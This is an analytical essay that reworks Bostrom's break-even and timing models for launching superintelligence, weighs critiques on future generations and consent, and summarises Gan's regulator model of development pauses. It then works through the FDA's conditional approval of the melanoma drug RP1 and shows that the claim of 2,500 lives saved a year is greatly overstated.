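Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average without it, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

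If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a 97 percent risk of extinction is worth taking. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about the same as a certain 40 years, yet most people would much rather have the 40. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

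The model also gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as one next year. Bostrom's later models often discount future years by 3 percent a year. At that rate, the simple model's 1,400 years are equivalent to about 33 and its 40 years to about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 percent.

### If the long lives are only a possibility

Bostrom gets the 97 percent figure by assuming that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone is certain to deliver the 1,400 years. Nobody has yet stopped ageing in a person, and there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a base rate. Bostrom also calculates a break-even risk of 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, but he still treats that smaller benefit as certain.

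Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of the long lifespan and otherwise no gain at all. Average remaining life after a launch that nobody dies in is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/176, or about 77 percent. The same calculation gives:

| Chance of the long lifespan | Break-even extinction risk | With future years discounted by 3 percent a year |
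|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 97% | 44% |
| 10 percent | 77% | 7% |
| 1 percent | 25% | 0.8% |

This is a simplification, because superintelligence might also extend life modestly, prevent wars or make life much better, but it shows which doubts matter. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the long lifespan won't happen still gets a break-even risk of 77 percent, because even a tenth of 1,400 years outweighs everything else. The figure falls to 7 percent only if they also doubt how much the distant years are worth.

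How long people would live without superintelligence is also uncertain. If there were a 10 percent chance that ordinary medical research would provide the same long lives, people's expected remaining life without superintelligence would be 176 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 87 percent. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to wait much longer.

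### Waiting for a safer launch

People who want a pause mostly want superintelligence later, when it is safer, so comparing "now" with "never" doesn't answer them. Bostrom's second model lets the extinction risk fall each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk, P, has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The rate at which safety work reduces the risk is r, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. In that case waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 19 percent. Bostrom's waiting times for several starting risks are below, and the last column comes from the formula:

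| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

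The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If the research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the delay, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom then splits the wait into two stages. The first ends when somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines only loosely but which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Until then, safety researchers can only work with weaker systems. In the second stage, AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely, so researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that during this stage the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, at 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. On these assumptions, the risk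 falls by almost half in the first 16 months.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is 20 years away, the risk of extinction from it is 20 percent today, and safety work reduces that risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can speed AGI up, the best plan is to pause for under four months once it exists, which leaves a risk of about 5 percent. If somebody could build AGI immediately, the best plan is to build it and then pause for 16 months, which leaves a risk of about 10 percent. By this calculation, people now alive should accept twice the risk of extinction to get the benefits 19 years sooner.

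Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. The case for moving quickly depends on his assumption that safety research makes its fastest progress after AGI exists. It also requires that a developer can stop at that point, with competitors close behind.

### What a year's pause costs

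At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.75 percent of the 8.3 billion now alive. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year saves more lives than it loses when the delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

This rough count gives every death equal weight, whether the person had a week or 80 years left, and leaves out everyone not yet born. It also slightly overstates the deaths caused by the pause, since the 62 million would have been saved only if the launch had gone well. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent, the pause would need to reduce it by about 0.6 percentage points to offset those deaths.

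Bostrom's timing model also conflicts with the daily death count. Its death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean about 570,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he starts from. That constant rate gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future, when most people now alive will still be fairly young. This doesn't affect the 97 percent figure, but it greatly overstates the harm of short delays. When the risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's model gives a wait of eight months. With a more realistic death rate of 0.75 to 1 percent a year, the same formula gives nine to eleven years.

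A long pause must still reduce risk substantially to be justified. Axios' *First look* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. If that meant a ten-year delay, about 620 million people would die in the meantime, so the delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 5 percent could not justify a ten-year delay by this calculation, even if it removed the risk entirely.

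The answer also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a year, and nearly any reduction in risk justifies the wait. For a patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year, the risk would have to fall by up to 10 percentage points to justify the same wait. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst-off should move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

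A badly designed pause could also do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including these:

- It comes too early, achieves little, and makes people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Development continues in military programmes or in less careful countries.
- Computing power keeps accumulating, so AI advances in a sudden jump once the pause ends.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

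He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, much shorter than many of the waits in his tables. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would be harder to end and might need intrusive enforcement. He gives no probabilities for these harms, so they can't yet be added to the count, though they are reasons to design a pause carefully.

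### Future people, preferences and consent

Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis covers only the interests of people now alive, assumes someone could simply choose the launch date, and doesn't support any particular policy. When he introduced the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

The restriction to people now alive matters most. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Häggström finds it especially odd coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found *longtermism*, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a pause would only make them wait for the benefits. If we count just one future generation as large as today's population, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.75 to about 0.37 percentage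 points. With ten such generations, it falls to about 0.07.

The restriction also leaves out the difference between extinction and other disasters. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of people who die. A 20 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 20 percent of people, although humanity would survive the second.

Some philosophers would leave future generations out of the calculation on principle, because they don't think failing to create happy people harms anyone. Bostrom was less categorical when critics raised similar objections to the omission in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He replied that he would not argue that the restricted view is correct, but that he sees it as one part of a more complicated morality and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also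 said that governments spend much less on future generations than on their current citizens. That shows only that governments give future people less weight, which doesn't justify giving them none, as the calculation does.

Häggström's second objection is that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He expects that an average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find it bizarre to be asked. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that people have other preferences. He argued that wanting one's children to live happily is a reason to wait, while wanting the same for one's parents is a reason to hurry. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has put off and may never write.

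The third objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, an omission Häggström calls "shockingly elitist". Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the informed consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before building superintelligence.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for themselves, and a patient who refuses the operation doesn't die when somebody else's goes wrong. When Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom had left the decision to a social planner, Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects that the actual decision won't be fully legitimate, whoever makes it. His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle the question of consent, because a favourable average wouldn't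 give developers the right to impose the risk if they didn't already have it.

A consent rule also harms dying patients who would gladly take the risk and never agreed to wait for a majority of the world. Their position is different from everyone else's, though, because a pause leaves them with an illness they already have, while a launch exposes others to a new danger. A majority vote also can't protect a minority from extinction, and no existing institution could hold one. National laws and international agreements are the nearest substitutes, but they leave out people whose governments don't represent them.

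### A pause when nobody knows how fast safety improves

In both of Bostrom's timing models, the decision-maker knows how quickly safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, examines what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate.

Gan models a single AI developer from the point when AI fully automates software engineering to the point when it beats top human experts at nearly everything. The developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

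The policy that Gan examines most closely has two steps:

1. For 12 months, all computing power goes to safety research.
2. The developer then follows its original schedule, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, it can do this with an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

If safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan's central assumption, this policy keeps both promises. It leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe if productivity is at that minimum, and a 2 percent risk if it matches the central assumption. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If productivity is below 57 percent of the central assumption, no policy can keep both promises. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can't tell whether any policy can.

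Several things change the answer:

| What changes | Result in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|
| Safety research achieves nothing | A slowdown that spreads development over 30 months raises the risk by 5.4 points, because dangerous models are in use for longer |
| The pause starts late | With the usual safety effort, a pause after about month 16 raises the risk, since the existing model is already dangerous |
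| Safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models, and half of the early lessons stop applying | The best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month 9 |
| Computing power keeps growing during the pause | Even a 12-month pause that teaches nothing lowers the risk by 4.7 points if it comes at the start, because the developer later spends less time at each dangerous stage |

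The last result could reverse if rapid progress is itself more dangerous, as Bostrom worries a sudden jump after a pause could be. Gan's model also assumes that the developer obeys the rules and that the danger ends once the final system is complete.

The fall from 75 to 8 percent depends on two judgements by the AI Futures Project and isn't a forecast. One is the 75 percent itself. The other is that a safety regime could cut the risk to about 40 percent, and Gan chose the model's central value for productivity to match it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent, scaling the model down would leave a risk of about 0.3 percent. That reduction of about 4.7 points is still much larger than the 0.75 points needed to justify a year's delay, although the catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control, which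 might not kill everyone.

People who want a pause also rely on an unproven benefit, because nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk. Like a regulator who asks for more evidence, they should be able to name the research they are waiting for.

In Bostrom's final model, the length of the pause depends on test results. Researchers test the AI repeatedly as they make it safer, and the more dangerous it is, the more likely it is to fail. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, good results allow an earlier launch, so the average pause falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly. Testing improves the expected result in all eight of his scenarios, but only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the AI fails.

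## A full worked case: a melanoma treatment said to save 2,500 lives a year

Most of the numbers for a new cancer treatment are public, so anyone can check a claim about lives lost to delay. Claims about superintelligence are harder to check because they depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

RP1, made by the American company Replimune, is a treatment for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. The FDA refused to approve it in July 2025 and again in April 2026. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the columnist Allysia Finley objected that a third of patients who hadn't responded to other immunotherapies went into remission after receiving RP1, and added that by a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" it "could save 2,500 lives each year". Marchand (2026) repeated the estimate in May in *Makary Must Go*, which calls for the FDA commissioner to be replaced.

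In August the FDA reversed its position and approved RP1, which Replimune now sells as Tudriqev. The delay in the death-toll formula is therefore about a year, counted from the first refusal.

Marchand quotes Finley's result without the working, so any account of it is a reconstruction. Melanoma kills roughly 8,000 Americans a year, and the response rate that Replimune reported was about a third. The likeliest calculation is

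about 7,500 melanoma deaths × 1/3 = 2,500.

### What the IGNYTE trial measured

RP1 is a modified herpes virus. A doctor injects it into a tumour, where it multiplies and kills cancer cells. It is also meant to prompt the immune system to attack tumours elsewhere in the body. Patients also receive nivolumab, one of several drugs that block PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells.

The evidence comes from a trial called IGNYTE, which began in 2018 as an exploratory study of several cancers. Replimune later added 140 people whose melanoma had grown despite at least eight weeks on a PD-1 drug. All received RP1 and nivolumab, so there was no comparison group.

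The main outcome was *response*, meaning that a patient's measured tumours shrank by at least 30 percent in total. Replimune counted 47 responders, and all visible cancer disappeared in 23 of them. So only about half of the third of patients Finley cited were in complete remission.

FDA staff counted differently. For 25 of the 47 responders, doctors had injected every tumour used to measure the response, or there had been no measurable tumour to begin with. An injection can shrink the tumour it goes into without doing anything for the others. Barnett (2026), in *BLA 125827 Vusolimogene oderparepvec (RP1)*, and the FDA's decision memo, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Liang, 2026), give these results:

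| Who counts | Responders | Response rate | Median length of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replimune: everyone | 47 of 140 | 33.6% | 24.8 months |
| FDA: the 25 count as failures | 22 of 140 | 15.7% | 14.1 months |
| FDA: only patients with an uninjected tumour | 22 of 91 | 24.2% | 14.1 months |

The second row is too harsh, because some of those 25 patients may have benefited throughout the body. The third is the fairest, and the FDA used it when it announced the approval.

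Even the 22 may include some doubtful cases. Doctors performed 115 biopsies and other procedures on the responders' tumours. One patient had a scalp tumour cut out and was counted as a partial responder the next day. Replimune recorded another patient's complete response as lasting 34 months, although the cancer had grown again within four months.

### Why the FDA refused, and what Replimune replied

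The FDA gave three main reasons for refusing. It didn't trust how Replimune had measured responses, it couldn't tell how much RP1 had added to nivolumab, and the patients were so varied that no earlier group made a good comparison. In the studies Barnett lists, between 7 and 54 percent of patients responded when doctors simply tried immunotherapy again.

Replimune's chief executive, Sushil Patel, said after the first refusal that the FDA hadn't raised these issues during its mid-cycle and late-cycle reviews, according to Pharmacy Times. The company also complained that the agency had changed its requirements, and RealClearHealth's *A Chance to Restore the FDA's Promise to Patients* repeats that charge.

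The record partly supports Replimune. The FDA gave RP1 "breakthrough" status in November 2024 and hadn't objected to an application based on IGNYTE. In Barnett's chronology, the complaint that Replimune had misapplied the response criteria first appears after the first refusal. But the FDA had warned Replimune in March 2021 that responses in injected tumours would be hard to interpret, and it had recommended a randomised trial. Replimune answered that giving some patients nivolumab alone might be unethical. Agrawal (2026), in another FDA presentation, *BLA 125827 Vusolimogene oderparepvec (RP1)*, points out that the company later started a randomised trial anyway.

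Replimune applied a third time in June 2026, adding three-year survival figures. On 30 July an advisory panel voted 10 to 3 that the IGNYTE results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", as Gardner (2026) reports in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*. Most members acknowledged the trial's flaws but gave more weight to the lack of alternatives and to the lasting responses in some patients. The FDA's clinical reviewers still opposed approval, and more senior officials overruled them. In announcing the approval, the FDA (2026) said it had also considered patient advocates and doctors who stressed how urgently these patients needed options.

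### What the 2,500 takes for granted

Finley's figure counts every response as a life saved. By March 2026, 11 of the 47 responders had died, while 33 of the 93 other patients were still alive. Responders lived much longer on average, but patients have to survive long enough to respond, and those with less cancer are more likely to do both. In November OncLive reported that patients in the trial spent most of their remaining time in good health. That matters greatly to them, but without a comparison group this finding can't show that RP1 extended their lives.

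The figure also depends on the assumption that everyone dying of melanoma could have had RP1 and would have responded as often as the people in IGNYTE. The approval covers only adults with skin melanoma that surgeons can't remove and that has grown despite a PD-1 drug. A Cure in Sight's *FDA Approves TUDRIQEV for Advanced Skin Melanoma* explains that the approval doesn't include people with melanoma of the eye. Patients with less cancer were also much more likely to respond. By Replimune's count, 47 percent of patients whose measured tumours added up to 50 millimetres or less responded (28 of 60), compared with 14 percent of those with more than 100 millimetres (6 of 43). People close to death from melanoma are more likely to resemble the second group.

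Finally, it assumes that nothing else would have helped. The FDA's list of alternatives includes nivolumab combined with ipilimumab, another immunotherapy (21 to 31 percent of patients respond), and lifileucel, which is made from the patient's own immune cells (31 percent). Among patients whose tumours have a particular mutation, 50 to 60 percent respond to drugs that target it. These rates come from different trials, so we can't use them to rank the treatments, but they show that many patients who responded to RP1 also had a chance of responding to another treatment.

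### Does RP1 add anything to nivolumab?

Supporters can point to responses in uninjected tumours. Among 108 patients with both injected and uninjected tumours, 31.5 percent responded in the injected ones and 28.7 percent in the uninjected ones. FDA staff reply that nivolumab alone could have shrunk the uninjected tumours. But in an earlier part of IGNYTE, 4 of 14 patients responded to RP1 alone, so RP1 also had some effect without nivolumab.

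The best evidence against RP1 comes from CERPASS, a randomised trial in 211 people with a different skin cancer. About 52.5 percent responded to RP1 plus a PD-1 drug, compared with 51.4 percent on the PD-1 drug alone. More patients had complete responses with RP1 (38 percent, compared with 25), but the trial missed both of its main goals. RP1's closest relative, another modified herpes virus called T-VEC, is also a discouraging precedent. The FDA approved it in 2015 for local treatment only, and according to its label, it has not been shown to lengthen survival.

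IGNYTE-3, the confirmatory trial, should settle the question for melanoma. It randomly assigns patients to RP1 with nivolumab or to a treatment their doctor chooses, and the main outcome is survival. Among the first 41 patients, 3 of the 23 given RP1 responded, and none of the other 18 did. If RP1 did nothing and three patients were going to respond anyway, all three would be in the RP1 group about 17 percent of the time. The early result is mildly encouraging, although only 13 percent of the RP1 group responded.

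### The calculation with other inputs

A better estimate needs three inputs besides the 8,000 deaths: how many of the people who die could have received RP1, how many of their deaths it would prevent if the benefit is real, and how likely the benefit is to be real.

The eligibility shares below are judgements. A rough way to estimate deaths prevented is to subtract the 15 to 20 percent who might respond to another PD-1 drug anyway, then count only responses that last two years. This leaves about 2 patients in 100 with the FDA's figures and about 8 with Replimune's. The middle value is halfway between these. The high value, 16, assumes every complete response is a permanent cure that no other treatment could have achieved.

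The middle value for the chance that the benefit is real is 30 percent, the share of earlier cancer drugs with accelerated approval that later proved to extend survival. A reader might halve it to 15 percent because of CERPASS, or double it to 60 percent because of the results in uninjected tumours.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 8,000 who could get RP1 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
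| Deaths prevented per 100 of them, if the benefit is real | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Chance that the benefit is real | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| **Expected deaths prevented a year** | **5** | **48** | **540** |

Even with all three inputs at their highest, the result is about a fifth of Finley's figure. If 40 percent of the 8,000 could get RP1, the treatment would have to save 78 percent of that group to prevent 2,500 deaths. Half of the patients in IGNYTE had died by March 2026.

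Changing one input at a time, with the other two at their middle values, shows which one matters most:

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share who could get RP1 | 24 | 84 |
| Deaths prevented per 100 | 19 | 154 |
| Chance that the benefit is real | 24 | 96 |

Added survival moves the answer most, and it is also what a trial without a comparison group can't measure.

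A count of lives saved understates RP1's potential benefit because it ignores patients who live longer but still die of melanoma. If the benefit is real and 3,200 patients a year gained an average of six months each, they would gain 1,600 years of life in total. With a 30 percent chance that the benefit is real, the expected gain is 480 years.

### Whether a small chance is worth taking

Most patients tolerated the side effects, mainly fatigue, fever and chills, though 31 percent had at least one severe problem. Liang lists two deaths possibly related to treatment. One followed an infection at the injection site, and the other was a heart attack within 30 days of the last nivolumab dose.

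The threshold formula can weigh this risk against the possible benefit if both are measured in years of life. Suppose preventing a melanoma death gives a patient ten more years, and a death from side effects takes away three. Among 100 patients, the middle estimate is five deaths prevented, a gain of 50 years. Two deaths in 140 patients is a rate of 1.4 per 100, a loss of about 4 years. Treatment is then worthwhile if the chance of a real benefit is above 4/50, or 8 percent. With the FDA's less favourable figures, the threshold is 20 percent. Both thresholds are below the base rate of 30 percent.

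Dermatology Times (2026) reports that melanoma progresses in more than half of patients after PD-1 treatment, and that some can't have the existing alternatives. These patients have little to lose by trying RP1, which is a good argument for approval even if it would save far fewer than 2,500 lives a year.

The argument is weaker for patients who have alternatives. Suppose 10 of the 100 take RP1 instead of a treatment that would have saved one of them. If RP1 doesn't work, the group loses another 10 years of life, and the threshold rises to 23 percent on the middle estimate and 47 percent on the FDA's figures. The case for refusal therefore depends more on the risk that patients will take RP1 instead of a better treatment than on RP1's side effects.

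### Three possible decisions

The FDA could have refused again and waited for IGNYTE-3, but it is unclear how long that would have taken. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, expected results in late 2027, but the FDA's schedule has the trial finishing in September 2030 and the final report arriving in March 2031. The earlier date may refer to an interim analysis. At the middle estimate, waiting four years would mean about 190 more deaths.

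A third refusal might also have ended the trial. Quartr's *Replimune Group (REPL) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) shows that the company had $195 million at the end of June and had lost $70 million in the previous three months. It had cut 55 percent of its staff in April, and it raised $141 million after the approval. If Replimune had collapsed, doctors might never have learned whether its drug works, though a company's need for money is not evidence that it does.

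A second option was to widen access to RP1 without approving it. The FDA's expanded access programme lets seriously ill people receive an experimental drug when they can't join a trial. Patients who qualified for IGNYTE-3 would still have had to enrol to get RP1, which would have protected the trial. But companies generally can't profit from drugs they supply this way, and Replimune could hardly have afforded to treat thousands of people at cost.

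The FDA chose conditional approval, which gives patients access now and gives Replimune income to finish the trial. The approval meets several of the conditions for a good staged permission, because the trial has a comparison group, began before the approval, and measures survival. But the approval doesn't expire if the trial runs late. Recruitment may also become harder, because Americans can now get RP1 without risking assignment to another treatment. The first 41 patients were all in the United States, and the trial needs about 400, so finishing it may depend heavily on recruiting in countries where RP1 isn't on sale.

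The approval also covers patients whom IGNYTE-3 excludes. The trial accepts only patients who have already had both a PD-1 drug and a drug of ipilimumab's type, but the approval requires only the PD-1 drug. More than half of the IGNYTE patients hadn't had both. Some patients can therefore now take RP1 before trying ipilimumab, and IGNYTE-3 won't show whether that is wise.

### The verdict

The claim that RP1 could save 2,500 lives a year puts the number far too high. It might prevent tens of deaths a year, and it may well prevent none. The FDA's reviewers were right that IGNYTE couldn't show a benefit, but conditional approval was still the better decision for patients with no good alternative. For patients who haven't yet tried ipilimumab and could tolerate it, the FDA should have waited for better evidence.

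The approval should end if patients in IGNYTE-3 do not live longer on RP1 than on the other treatments, or if recruitment stalls and the trial can no longer show whether they do.

A result in between would be harder to act on. If about 280 of the 400 patients die during the trial, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 28 percent cut in the death rate. But it would have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an increase in three-year survival from 40 to 45 percent, which is about the size of the middle estimate. The FDA should decide before the results arrive what it will do if patients on RP1 live slightly longer but the difference could be due to chance. A reasonable rule would be to keep RP1 available only to patients with no alternative, and to require a larger trial.
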